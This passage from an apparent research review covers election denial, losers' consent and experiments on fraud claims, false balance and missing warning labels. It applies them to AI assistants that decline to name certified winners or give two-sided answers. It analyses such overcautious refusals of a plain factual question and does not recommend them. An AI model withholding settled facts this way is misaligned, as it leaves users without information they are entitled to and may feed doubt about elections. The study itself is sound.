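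States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, published on December 2, followed the same 1,222 people through the 2026 midterms, which the Democrats won. The share of Democrats who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%, though in a sample this size that change could be partly chance. In a much larger survey, Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, found that 81% of people who voted for Republican candidates were confident in the count of their own vote.

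Republicans therefore lost a national election without anything like the 2020 collapse in trust, although many of them had predicted decisive fraud. But the midterms were a milder test, because Trump's office was not at stake and many Republican voters saw their own candidate win one of the hundreds of separate races. People also tend to trust the count of their own ballot more than the national count, so the 81% is weak evidence that Republicans accepted the overall result.

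### Doubts on the left after 2004, 2016 and 2024

Democrats have also doubted results, as the theory predicts. Murthi, Uscinski and colleagues (2021) note in *The 2020 presidential election and beliefs about fraud* that earlier research had found electoral losers the most likely to express doubts about an election's integrity.

After the 2004 election, some Democrats alleged that John Kerry had lost Ohio because of faulty voting machines and other irregularities. Kerry conceded the day after the election. One senator and a group of House members later objected to Ohio's electoral votes, but both chambers rejected the objection by wide margins. Hillary Clinton also conceded the day after the 2016 election, though she later called Trump an illegitimate president. Many Democrats believed that Russian interference had tainted that election. Some believed that Russia had changed the vote totals,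 but investigators found no evidence that it had.

In 2024, rumours of a rigged count spread online among some Harris supporters, but PBS News found no organised Democratic effort to prevent the handover of power. AlterNet's *'Didn’t play the same'*, which summarises a New York Times report, cites surveys by the research group Bright Line Watch in which 89% of all respondents recognised Trump's 2024 victory as legitimate, compared with 65% for Biden's in November 2020.

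The share of Democrats who doubted the 2024 result depends on the survey question. In Stewart's survey, 21% did not express confidence in the national count, compared with 78% of Republicans in 2020. In an Ipsos poll cited by the advocacy group Issue One, 37% did not call the election legitimate and accurate, compared with 74% of Republicans in 2020.

Some of the Democratic doubt was probably about access to voting rather than fraud. Daniller reports that Democrats are less likely than Republicans to think American elections let every eligible person vote, and much more likely to think they prevent ineligible people from voting. A Democrat who calls an election unfair may therefore mean that some citizens could not vote, while accepting that officials counted the ballots correctly. An assistant can discuss that criticism of the rules without casting doubt on who won.

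### Whether people believe what they tell pollsters

Someone who doesn't believe Biden stole the 2020 election might still tell a pollster that he did, to show support for Trump. Political scientists call this expressive responding. If it accounted for most election denial in surveys, far fewer people would believe the election was stolen than the polls suggest.

Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, looked for insincere answers in four online surveys between November 2020 and September 2021. They first asked a random third of respondents to set aside their feelings about the people involved and report what they believed to be true. On a scale from 0 (Biden would definitely have won without fraud) to 1 (he definitely won only because of fraud), Republicans averaged 0.404 without the request, and the request lowered this by only 0.005.

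They also ran a list experiment, which lets people admit to a belief without revealing it individually. One group saw four statements, such as "I voted in the election", and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group saw the same four plus the statement that Biden won only because of fraud. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with the added statement:

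share who agree = average count with the statement − average count without it

Across all parties, the averages were about 1.46 and 1.17, for an estimated share of roughly 28%. Among Republicans, the method gave an estimate of 53%, compared with 55% from the direct question. The margin of error is wide, so the direct question could have overstated Republican belief by as much as 12 points.

Graham and Yair then tested whether people were using the fraud question to express something else. Some respondents could first say how much fraud they thought had occurred, or that electing Biden was the wrong decision. Republicans who did so were no less likely to blame fraud for the result.

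The last tests gave respondents a chance to win money for correct predictions. In late November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would still be president after inauguration day. When the same people chose a ticket for a $100 prize draw that would pay out only if they were right, 20.9% bet on Trump. About a fifth of the predictions that he would remain president were therefore probably insincere. In July 2021, when rumours held that Trump would return to office by the end of August, the researchers offered a random half of respondents a $500 draw. The offer made almost no difference, with 14.5% of Republicans betting on his return, compared with 14.9% who predicted it with nothing at stake.

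These bets can't prove whether people believed the claim, because a person can believe that fraud decided the election and still expect the courts to do nothing about it. Graham and Yair also recruited their respondents from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose users don't represent Republicans as a whole. But the tests have different weaknesses, and their results mostly agree. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), adds another honesty test and again concludes that nearly everyone who endorsed the claim believed it.

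The political scientist Elizabeth Connors is more sceptical of the polls. Her research suggests that sincere believers put social pressure on other Republicans to agree with them. The list experiment should have reduced that pressure but barely changed the answers, although people answering anonymous online surveys may feel little pressure to begin with. *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of the wider literature, finds the evidence for insincere answers "limited and ambiguous". It also argues that insincerity would not be good news, because partisans often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that guide their behaviour whether or not they believe the claims.

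About half of the people in Graham and Yair's surveys who sincerely believed that fraud had decided the 2020 election were confident of it, and the other half thought it probable. The confident half held stable views over time. If an assistant's answer changes anyone's mind about 2020, in either direction, that person is more likely to be from the unsure half or to have no opinion yet.

### From doubt to withdrawn consent

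In early 2021 about two-thirds of Republicans told AP-NORC that Biden was not legitimately elected, and PBS News reports that the belief persisted throughout his presidency. Tens of millions of people held it. A few thousand of them attacked the Capitol or supported the attack at the scene. Most of the others kept obeying federal law, so this belief on its own rarely leads people to withdraw consent in practice.

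Denial of the 2020 result still did harm. Few of the people who broke into the Capitol to stop the certification would have had a reason to do so if they had believed that Biden won. But Trump had spread the claim and summoned supporters to Washington for that day, so the attack isn't evidence of what the belief would have led to without a leader directing the people who held it. An AI assistant that declines to say who won might add to the doubt without calling on anyone to act.

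PBS News reported that threats against local election officials rose sharply after 2020 and that many experienced administrators left their jobs. The timing and the choice of targets suggest that fraud claims were a cause. Even a very small share of people who believe these claims can drive officials out, because a few threatening calls may be enough to make one resign.

Doubt also has more effect when the doubter holds office. The New Mexico commissioners who refused to certify a primary because they doubted the voting machines gave in within days, after the state's highest court ordered them to certify. Such refusals are clearer evidence than any poll that doubt can lead people to withdraw consent, though an official may cite machines as a pretext for a partisan decision.

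The evidence on turnout is only correlational. In *When Americans Trust Elections, They Are More Likely To Vote*, the States United Democracy Center matched 1,140 people's answers from October 2024 to official voting records and found that those with less confidence in elections voted less often. The group estimates that low confidence kept 4.7 to 5.7 million Americans from voting. But people who care little about politics may both distrust elections and stay home, and statistical controls cannot fully rule out that explanation. The 2024 turnout of Trump's supporters also does not fit well with the claim that distrust keeps people from voting, because only 28% of them thought American elections were fair just before they voted and won.

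## Experiments on politicians' claims of fraud

In 2020 Republican voters learned of Trump's defeat and heard his fraud claims at the same time, so polls cannot separate their effects. To isolate the effect of the claims, several teams have randomly assigned people to see real statements by politicians about election fraud and then measured their trust in elections. The results mainly concern the third and fourth steps of the chain (belief about the result and trust in election administration).

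### Why people take cues from leaders

Voters see their own polling place for a few minutes and learn about the rest of the election from other people. Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* that elite cues may be especially influential because the public can observe so little of how officials run elections.

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller gave what is now the standard account of how such cues work, in three steps. People receive a message if they pay enough attention to politics. They accept it if it seems to fit their existing loyalties, which they judge partly by who is speaking. When a pollster later asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever comes to mind most easily. On this account, a cue works best when people know which side the speaker is on. A Republican is more likely than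 a Democrat to accept a fraud claim from Trump, and hearing it often makes it come to mind more easily.

In *Following the Leader Against Democracy*, Mello and Jurado (2026) applied this model to Brazil's 2022 election. Before the vote, President Jair Bolsonaro repeatedly attacked the country's electronic voting machines without evidence. Mello and Jurado interviewed the same voters in five rounds. In every round, fewer than 20% of Bolsonaro's supporters completely trusted the machines, and trust was 23 percentage points lower among those who expected him to lose than among his other supporters. People who switched to Bolsonaro during the campaign also tended to lose trust. They may have adopted his view, but some may have switched because they already distrusted the machines.

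### Republican claims after the 2018 midterms

For *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021), Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues surveyed 4,283 Americans through the polling company YouGov in December 2018 and January 2019. They used tweets that Trump, Florida's governor Rick Scott and the senators Lindsey Graham and Marco Rubio had posted just after the midterms, making unfounded allegations of fraud while officials were still counting votes. They randomly assigned participants to see one of four sets of messages: non-political tweets, four fraud tweets, eight fraud tweets, or four fraud tweets plus four from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and the New York Times that contradicted the allegations.

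Everyone then answered seven questions about the election, such as how confident they were that officials had counted the ballots fairly. The researchers combined each person's answers into a single score. The table shows how scores differed from those of people who saw only non-political tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person).

| Group | Four fraud tweets | Four fraud tweets and four fact-checks | Eight fraud tweets |
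|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.147 | −0.092 | −0.168 |
| Republicans | −0.184 | −0.176 | −0.27 |
| People who approved of Trump | −0.211 | −0.190 | −0.34 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.27 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 39th percentile. That is a considerable drop for eight tweets, but the researchers measured it in the same survey, so they could not tell how long it lasted. Neither dose significantly reduced confidence among Democrats.

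The fact-checks did little. In the whole sample, they seem to have undone over a third of the damage, but that difference could be due to chance, and among Republicans they undid almost none. The experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit, so it doesn't show that fact-checks are useless. Berlinski and colleagues also suggest that Republicans might have been more likely to believe corrections from conservative outlets. Other research is more encouraging, including *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026).

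The fraud tweets did not change participants' belief that ballots are secure from tampering. None of the tweets had questioned this, so participants seem to have responded to the particular allegations instead of becoming more cynical about everything. Support for democracy as a system also stayed almost the same.

### Trump's tweets before the 2020 election

Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, tested the effects of repeated exposure to Trump's tweets in the last weeks of the 2020 campaign. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 2,151 took part in the first of two rounds. In each round, participants read 20 real tweets. Ten were the same for everyone, and the other ten, depending on the participant's group, were attacks on the integrity of the election, breaches of other democratic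 norms, or ordinary presidential messages.

On average, the attacks on the election changed trust in elections by −0.001 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. But trust had fallen by 0.24 among people who approved of Trump's performance and risen by 0.11 among people who did not. Approvers made up 31.6% of the sample, so the two effects cancelled out:

0.316 × (−0.24) + 0.684 × 0.11 ≈ 0

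An experiment on AI non-answers could produce the same kind of misleading average if a refusal lowered trust among one candidate's voters and raised it among the other's.

People who approved of Trump also agreed more strongly that elections are rigged in favour of the other party, by an average of 0.24 points on a six-point scale. They agreed less that people should accept election losses peacefully, but only in the first round. That question was the experiment's closest measure of losers' consent, so there is less evidence that fraud claims weaken consent than that they weaken trust. General support for democracy and for political violence did not measurably change. Clayton and colleagues warn that a survey like theirs could easily miss a small number of extremists willing to act.

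Most participants had probably heard Trump's claims many times before the experiment began, which would have made ten or twenty more tweets less effective. The sample was politically varied but not nationally representative.

Later research has found similar effects, but not always lasting ones. Dolan (2023) describes an experiment in which reading Trump's norm-breaking tweets made his supporters less favourable to political equality and inclusiveness. Before the 2024 election, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people a video of Trump alleging fraud (*Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*). Trust in the vote count fell, but a week later there was no sign of the effect. Trust rose among people who watched an official video about election security just before Trump's, but that gain had also disappeared a week later.

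Some evidence on behaviour comes from Georgia, which held two Senate runoffs in January 2021 while Trump was still disputing the presidential result. PsyPost reports on a study that found a modest drop in turnout among Trump supporters, followed by a return to normal in later elections.

### Republicans who defended the 2020 result

Party leaders may be able to raise their supporters' trust in elections as well as lower it. In *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections* (2023), Clayton and Willer randomly assigned 2,101 Republican voters to see real messages from Republican politicians defending the 2020 election, similar messages from Democrats, or nothing about the election. The Republican speakers included former president George W. Bush, Senator Susan Collins and former attorney general William Barr. *Why the January 6 hearings could be a game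 changer* (Clayton and Willer, 2022) reports that voters who saw the Republican messages were five percentage points more likely than either other group to call the election legitimate, and six points more likely to trust the electoral process.

These voters also gave higher estimates of how many Republican politicians accepted the result, and a statistical analysis suggested that these higher estimates explained the change in their own views. That explanation is less certain than the main finding, because Clayton and Willer randomised the messages but not what voters believed about the party. But it fits Zaller's account, in which people look to their own side to learn what to think.

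Such messages do not always work. In another experiment, statements by Arnold Schwarzenegger and Mitch McConnell, both Republicans, had no effect on Republican voters. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compare the two experiments and suggest that the number of speakers, or who they are, may matter. The experiments also measured different things. The one with Schwarzenegger and McConnell measured commitment to democratic norms, such as conceding a close race, and people may hold those views more firmly than their views about a single election.

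### Leaders who say nothing

All these experiments tested statements by politicians, but politicians often stay silent about a defeat. Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress* found that 34% of losing Republican candidates made no public statement on the result in 2020, while 45% conceded and about one in five denied the result. In 2022, 32% said nothing, 59% conceded and 8% refused to concede. These counts don't show how the silence affected voters.

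*Presidential Election Concessions* reports that, across countries, concessions in presidential elections from 1980 to 2024 were followed by fewer protests, including protests alleging fraud. But candidates conceded more often in democracies than in autocracies. Elections in democracies are usually cleaner, which could explain both the concessions and the lower number of protests.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a losing candidate's acceptance probably protects trust, but that researchers had not yet demonstrated this. They name experiments on policy debates as the closest evidence. In one such experiment, 1,394 people learned that a decision had gone against them, and some also saw a message from a politician on the losing side. *S.I. 10 Effects on losers* reports that a general "good loser" message raised ratings of the decision's fairness slightly, by 0.30 points compared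 with no message. Even a message in which the politician only lamented the loss raised them by 0.22 points.

The effect on consent was weaker. *S.I. 12 Numbered answer scale* reports that acceptance of the decision rose by only 0.15 points after a general good-loser message, which could easily be chance. An earlier study in the same research, reported in *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, found no measurable change in people's willingness to accept or comply with the decision.

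Seeing no message from a politician also differs from being refused an answer. Participants who saw no message hadn't asked for one and probably didn't notice its absence. Someone who asks an assistant who won the 2020 election and gets no answer will notice, and may wonder why. Voters might react similarly when a politician dodges the question in an interview, but none of these experiments tested that.

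### How far an assistant resembles a political leader

Whether an AI can be compared with a political leader depends first on its perceived allegiance. Trump's tweets lowered trust only among his supporters, and Republicans did not respond to Democrats who defended the 2020 result. Most AI companies have not declared a party, so users have to guess which side they are on. In October 2026, some observers thought Google was courting Trump, while some conservatives regard the large technology companies as left-leaning.

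A Republican who thinks an assistant leans left would probably discount the answer "Biden won", much as Republicans in Clayton and Willer's experiment discounted the Democrats. If so, withholding the answer from that user does little harm. But a non-answer from that assistant might do more to persuade the user that the result is doubtful than a non-answer from an assistant the user considers friendly, because it could look like a reluctant admission. Which effect is larger depends on how many partisans think assistants favor one side, and on which side they think that is.

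The US government's chatbot refuses to name the 2020 winner, and this is closer to a leader's cue than a refusal from a private company's chatbot would be. Lotz called it "Trump's AI chatbot", and anyone who thinks of it that way will assume it favors Trump.

A fraud claim also encourages listeners to trust the result less, while an AI's refusal to answer contains no allegation. Even the fraud tweets of 2018 had no effect on the one belief about the election that they did not question. Users have to interpret a refusal themselves, and the observers who complained about AI Mode drew conclusions about Google, not the votes.

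The two-sided answer is much more like a leader's claim, because a sentence such as "Republicans say fraud decided the outcome" attributes a position to the party by name. Clayton and Willer's results suggest that Republican voters adjust their views to match what they think Republican politicians believe, so an assistant with no allegiance can still pass on a partisan cue. The answer may also exaggerate the party's unity by leaving out Republicans such as Bush and Barr who accepted the result.

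People also defer to expertise, whatever the speaker's party. Berlinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bethany Albertson and Kimberly Guiler told people that "experts" believed the 2016 election was vulnerable to manipulation and fraud. This raised perceptions of fraud and lowered both confidence in the electoral system and willingness to accept the outcome. It is the strongest evidence here that a source without a party label can weaken losers' consent, and many users may well regard an assistant as a kind of expert. But the experts in the experiment made an alarming claim, and an assistant comes close to doing the same if it hedges by mentioning "questions about the count", though not if it simply refuses to answer.

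A refusal could still seem more suspicious to users who expect the assistant to know every public fact, because they may look for a special reason why it won't answer such an easy question. Users who expect chatbots to fail will think little of it. Referring users to state and local election officials may be less risky than a bare refusal, provided that they follow the link, because many of them trust those officials. In a survey that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cite, half of Americans said they trusted these officials to judge whether elections are fair, far more than chose any other source.

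AI neutrality only weakly resembles politicians' fraud claims in **repetition**. Trump made the same accusation for years and other politicians echoed it, but few people are likely to ask an assistant about the 2020 result more than once or twice. In the 2018 experiment, seeing eight tweets instead of four lowered confidence among Trump's approvers by a further 0.128 standard deviations, although the extra tweets made no measurable difference in the whole sample. The effects did not simply build up over time. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, the belief that elections are rigged rose by 0.43 points in the first round, more than the average over the whole study.

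If a video of Trump alleging fraud has no detectable effect after a week, a single refusal by an AI to confirm the result is unlikely to create a lasting belief in fraud by itself. Repeated refusals would matter more among people already hearing fraud claims from politicians they trust.

### New doubt and permission to keep doubting

A non-answer could lead someone who accepted the result to doubt it, or help someone who already doubts it keep doubting. The R Street Institute (2021) describes the second effect among Democrats after 2016, arguing that Hillary Clinton's talk of illegitimacy gave a "permission structure" to voters who were already struggling to accept Trump's victory.

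The fraud experiments mostly compare group averages, so they cannot easily show whether confident people started to doubt or doubters became surer of their doubts. When average confidence falls by a quarter of a standard deviation, either may have happened. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure each person's view beforehand and report the results for confident people and doubters separately.

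Permission seems the more likely of the two with an assistant. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cite research showing that the winner effect can appear without any cue from a leader. Many losing voters therefore have some doubt before they ask an assistant, and a refusal can leave that doubt in place without adding to it.

Some of these people may be open to changing their minds. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues report that as evidence against the fraud claims accumulated, the share of Republicans who said they rejected Biden's legitimacy on "suspicion only" rose from 15% to 30%, while the share who said they had "solid evidence" fell from 54% to 33%. People who only suspect fraud have more reason to ask about it, and less reason to dismiss the answer, than people who believe they have solid evidence.

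A two-sided answer could also make belief in fraud seem socially acceptable. Connors warns that public discussion of Republicans' belief in fraud reinforces the idea that Republicans are supposed to believe in it. An answer that presents fraud as the Republican position does this for one user at a time. A bare refusal avoids this because it doesn't mention what either party thinks.

The harm in allowing an assistant to refuse depends on what would have happened otherwise. A doubter who gets a refusal may be no worse off than if they had never asked, but they lose whatever effect a clear answer would have had. Press fact-checks had almost no effect on Republicans who saw them in 2018, while Republicans who heard from their own party's politicians became five points more likely to call the 2020 election legitimate. The closer the effect of an assistant's clear answer would be to that of the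 politicians' statements, the more harm a refusal does.

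## Experiments on two-sided reporting and missing warning labels

An assistant that answers "Democrats say Biden won fairly, while Republicans say fraud decided the outcome" is much like a news story that quotes one expert on each side of a lopsided question. If it names the winners of some elections but not others, its silence is similar to a missing warning label on a headline when other headlines in the list have one. Researchers have run experiments on both kinds of reporting. Their findings bear on the second and third steps of the chain, which are what people infer from a non-answer and whether their belief about the election result changes.

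### Two opposing comments beside a lopsided count

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether a pair of opposing comments distorts people's picture of expert opinion even when they are also shown exactly how many experts hold each view. Three of the experiments, each with 195 to 301 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, used ten unnamed films. Critics had largely praised five of them and were divided about the other five. One group of participants saw only how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed or negative. Another group also saw excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, and Koehler told them that the excerpts came from the two extremes. Both groups estimated each film's overall score on a review website, from 0 to 100.

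People who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the praised films and the others than people who saw only the counts. The excerpts should have made little difference, since the counts already included both reviews. The drop was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments, and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. Even in the third experiment, participants still knew which films the critics liked, since their average estimate for the praised films was 84.0 instead of 88.9. They also rated the agreement among critics about one standard deviation lower, which is a large effect. Part of it may be reasonable, because they had just read two contradictory reviews of every film.

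In the fourth experiment, which is closer to politics, Koehler gave 402 people one of four statements about economic policy and told them what percentage of a panel of leading US economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On one statement, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. On the two statements that nearly all the economists supported, the comments made the economists seem less united, and people who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. These effects were modest, accounting for about 2 to 3% of the variation in people's answers. The comments made little difference to how united the economists seemed on the two statements that divided them. Whether the percentages came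 before or after the comments made no measurable difference to perceived agreement.

Koehler offers several possible explanations. People may not take into account that someone picked the dissenting comment because it dissented. Seeing one comment on each side may also lead them to picture opinion as split in two, which pulls their estimates towards the middle. Or the conflict itself may make them feel less sure of anything. The experiments did not establish which of these explanations applied.

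Suppose an assistant answers that courts and recounts upheld Biden's win but that Trump and his allies say fraud decided it. This answer is accurate and includes the weight of the evidence. Koehler's results suggest that some readers would still think the courts and auditors were more divided than they were, though this might not change who they think won. Koehler studied what people think experts believe, and chose subjects on which few participants would have strong views.

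Experiments with full news articles have had mixed results. Koehler cites several in which balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers see more disagreement among experts. In another, a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed.

### Whether a statement of the evidence repairs the damage

Megan Imundo and David Rapp ran three experiments in which people saw statements from climate change deniers, either alone or paired with arguments from climate scientists. The denials reduced people's faith in the experts even when paired with a scientist's argument, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021). This happened no matter who made the denial. The finding is relevant to elections because the person alleging fraud is usually a politician, not an expert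 on counting votes.

Imundo and Rapp also found that participants gave less weight to climate change deniers when they read a statement emphasising that experts broadly agree about climate change. The university's summary gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much the statement helped. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) likewise reports that telling readers how much expert support each claim has can reduce some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

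These findings and Koehler's can both be true because the comparisons differ. Imundo and Rapp found that adding a statement of the consensus to denials helped, while Koehler found that adding opposing comments to a statement of the consensus hurt. An assistant that must describe the dispute, for instance because the user asked why some people think the 2020 election was stolen, will probably mislead fewer people if it also gives the results of the court cases and recounts. If the user asked only who won, adding the dispute to a plain answer is likely to make the result seem less settled than it is.

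Koehler describes an experiment on vaccines in which figures about scientific agreement did more to offset false balance when they appeared with a photograph of scientists. Most chatbot answers are plain text, so an assistant's count of dismissed lawsuits may offset false balance less than it would with an accompanying image.

### News that leaves a dispute unresolved

A two-sided answer might also convince people that nobody can find out what happened. Raymond Pingree tested something like this with 538 college students, who each read one of four versions of an invented news story about an invented health care bill. Opponents in the story claimed that the bill would cost far more than its supporters said and that it duplicated an existing programme. Two versions only reported these claims, while the other two gave facts showing which side was right.

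The students then answered questions about politics in general, such as whether they could "figure out the facts behind most political disputes" if they wanted to. Among students interested in health care, those who had read an unresolved story felt less able to find the truth, according to Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find The Truth* (2011). Pingree speculated that this feeling could lead people to stop following politics or to tolerate dishonest politicians, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

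By the same reasoning, a user who gets a two-sided answer about the 2020 election might decide that no one can know who won. A survey question about fraud could miss this change, because the user does not believe the election was stolen. But the user would still have less reason to regard the winner's authority as rightful.

A later experiment, reported in Pingree, Brossard and McLeod's *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking* (2014), found that stories that settled a factual dispute could correct readers' beliefs. Readers also rated such stories as better journalism and were more likely to want news from the same kind of source again. However, the American Press Institute reports that readers with little interest in the subject found politics more complicated after reading these stories.

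People who ask an assistant who won an election have at least some interest in the answer, so they're probably more like the interested readers. The uninterested readers are a better guide to someone who comes across an AI summary while searching for something else. A short statement that Biden won is also much simpler than a news story that works through the evidence on a bill, and may not have the same drawback.

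### The implied truth effect

After the 2016 election, Facebook began attaching warnings to some false news stories. Fact-checkers could not examine every story, so many false ones had no warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested whether readers would take a missing warning as a sign that a story was true.

In the first study, 5,271 people on Mechanical Turk rated the accuracy of 24 actual headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it by 0.032. It also raised the perceived accuracy of the other headlines, both true and false, by 0.011, which is the implied truth effect. This effect was tiny, but about a third as large as the warning's effect on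 the headlines that carried it, and it did not differ measurably between Trump and Clinton supporters.

In the second study, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people who sometimes share political content whether they would consider sharing each headline. They explained the labelling rule beforehand and told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, one saw only bold red "FALSE" stamps, and one saw both these and "TRUE" stamps.

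| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share the false headlines that the fact-checkers had missed. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, because a missing stamp was then no longer evidence that a headline was accurate. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true (80%), compared with 50% of the whole list. In the group with both stamps, four of the eight unstamped headlines were true, the same share as in the whole list.

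The last figure in the table is the closest match to an assistant that confirms some election results but not others. Willingness to share true headlines without a stamp fell from 40.9% to 35.2% when other true headlines had one. Pennycook and colleagues had not predicted this fall, because participants knew that an unstamped headline was unchecked. People may have preferred to share headlines with official approval when they could, without thinking the others less accurate. The result suggests that withholding confirmation can make people less willing to share a true statement, but not that they stop believing it.

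More recent experiments have found similar effects with labels for AI-generated images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, in which labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts. The labels' effect on how people saw unlabelled images was about a fifth as large as their direct effect on labelled ones. People seem to draw conclusions from missing labels, though weaker ones than from the labels themselves.

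### What a user can infer from silence

Pennycook and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to show that even a perfectly rational reader could draw such conclusions. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that will not say who won. In this context, the rule is:

odds of fraud after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the election was stolen ÷ chance of silence if it was not)

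The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that an election was stolen, which is odds of 3 to 7. The user also believes that the assistant is twice as likely to stay silent if the election was stolen as if it was not. Silence then doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or about 46%. If the user knows that the assistant is silent about every election, silence is equally likely in both cases, so the user's estimate stays at 30%.

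The table adds two other beliefs that a user might hold about the assistant.

| What the user believes about the assistant | Chance of silence if stolen | Chance of silence if not stolen | Estimate of fraud after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is silent about every election | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| It tends to avoid results that may be unsound | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| It leans left and would name Biden almost regardless of the facts | 5% | 1% | 68% |
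| It wants to please Trump and would gladly report real fraud | 40% | 80% | 18% |

For the user who thinks the assistant leans left, a plain statement that Biden won would lower the estimate of fraud only from 30% to 29%. Silence would more than double the estimate, because it looks like a reluctant admission of fraud. The user who thinks the company wants to please Trump would take silence as a sign that the company has no real proof of fraud, since it would have announced any it had.

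The same silence can therefore raise, lower or not change a user's estimate, depending on what the user believes about the assistant's policy. Users rarely know the policy. A user who thinks it equally likely that the assistant is silent about every election or that it avoids unsound results would arrive at about 36%.

If a company's assistant declines all election questions, publishing that rule would help, though not with everyone. Pennycook and colleagues told participants in the group that saw both stamps that headlines without a stamp were unchecked. Even so, 16.0% said afterwards that they thought fact-checkers had verified those headlines. Some users will probably miss or misunderstand the company's rule similarly, and others will not believe it.

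Most users won't revise their beliefs as exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. But the Bayesian model correctly predicted that "TRUE" stamps would remove the implied truth effect, which suggests that people's intuitions roughly follow the rule. That result is little evidence of how large the ratio is for a typical user of an assistant, and the 46% in the example depends entirely on that ratio.

### Differences between a headline and a direct question

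Someone scrolling through headlines can easily overlook a missing label. In the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, many participants may not have noticed the warnings. A person who asks an assistant a direct question expects an answer and will notice when none comes, so they are more likely to infer something from the omission than participants in the label experiments were. But unlike those participants, the user can rephrase the question, try another product or follow a link the assistant provides. A user who learns within half a minute that Biden won has little reason to keep wondering about the result, though they may still have questions about the company.

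Prior opinions probably make a large change of belief about 2020 less likely. Koehler's participants knew only what they were told about the films in the experiment, and Pingree's bill did not exist, but most American adults already have a view about the 2020 election. False balance and silence may have more influence on people who were children at the time, or on beliefs about less familiar certified results, such as a close governor's race in another state or an election abroad.

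Two-sided election answers also usually quote parties, and readers know that parties want to win. Some readers will discount both claims and look for a neutral source, which is more sensible than assuming the truth lies halfway between them. Others will give more weight to their own party's claim, as Republicans did when politicians from their party defended the 2020 result. Koehler's experiments involved films and economists and gave participants no side to take, so they cannot show how often partisans would respond in either way.

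Most of these experiments measured reactions within minutes. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. In that study, 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa saw true and false claims about the 2024 Paris Olympics and answered questions again after the Games. Fact-checks that confirmed true statements improved people's judgments of those statements by 0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted. Confirming that Biden won would probably achieve much less, because few people have loyalties about the Olympics as strong as those about Trump. But for a user who is merely unsure who won, an assistant that doesn't name the winner may be withholding a larger and longer-lasting benefit than the small effects of missing labels suggest.

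## Experiments in which an AI could not settle a claim

The experiments on headlines and news stories tested journalists' habits, not an AI's answers. Two research teams have run more relevant studies, measuring what people think of a political claim after an AI fails to say whether it is true. Belief in false claims rose in one study, and trust in them fell in the other.

### Two headlines that ChatGPT could not judge

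DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines about US politics. Half were true, and equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. Some people saw only the headlines and said whether they believed each one. Others also saw what ChatGPT replied when asked whether the claim was likely to be true. The researchers had collected these replies in January 2023 from a version of GPT-3.5 that could not search the web and is no longer available.

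The table compares people who had to see ChatGPT's replies with people who saw only the headlines. The figures adjust for age and education.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's reply | Number of headlines | Change in belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 |
| False | Called false | 18 | +2.9 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 (could be chance) |
| True | Called true | 3 | +4.8 (could be chance) |
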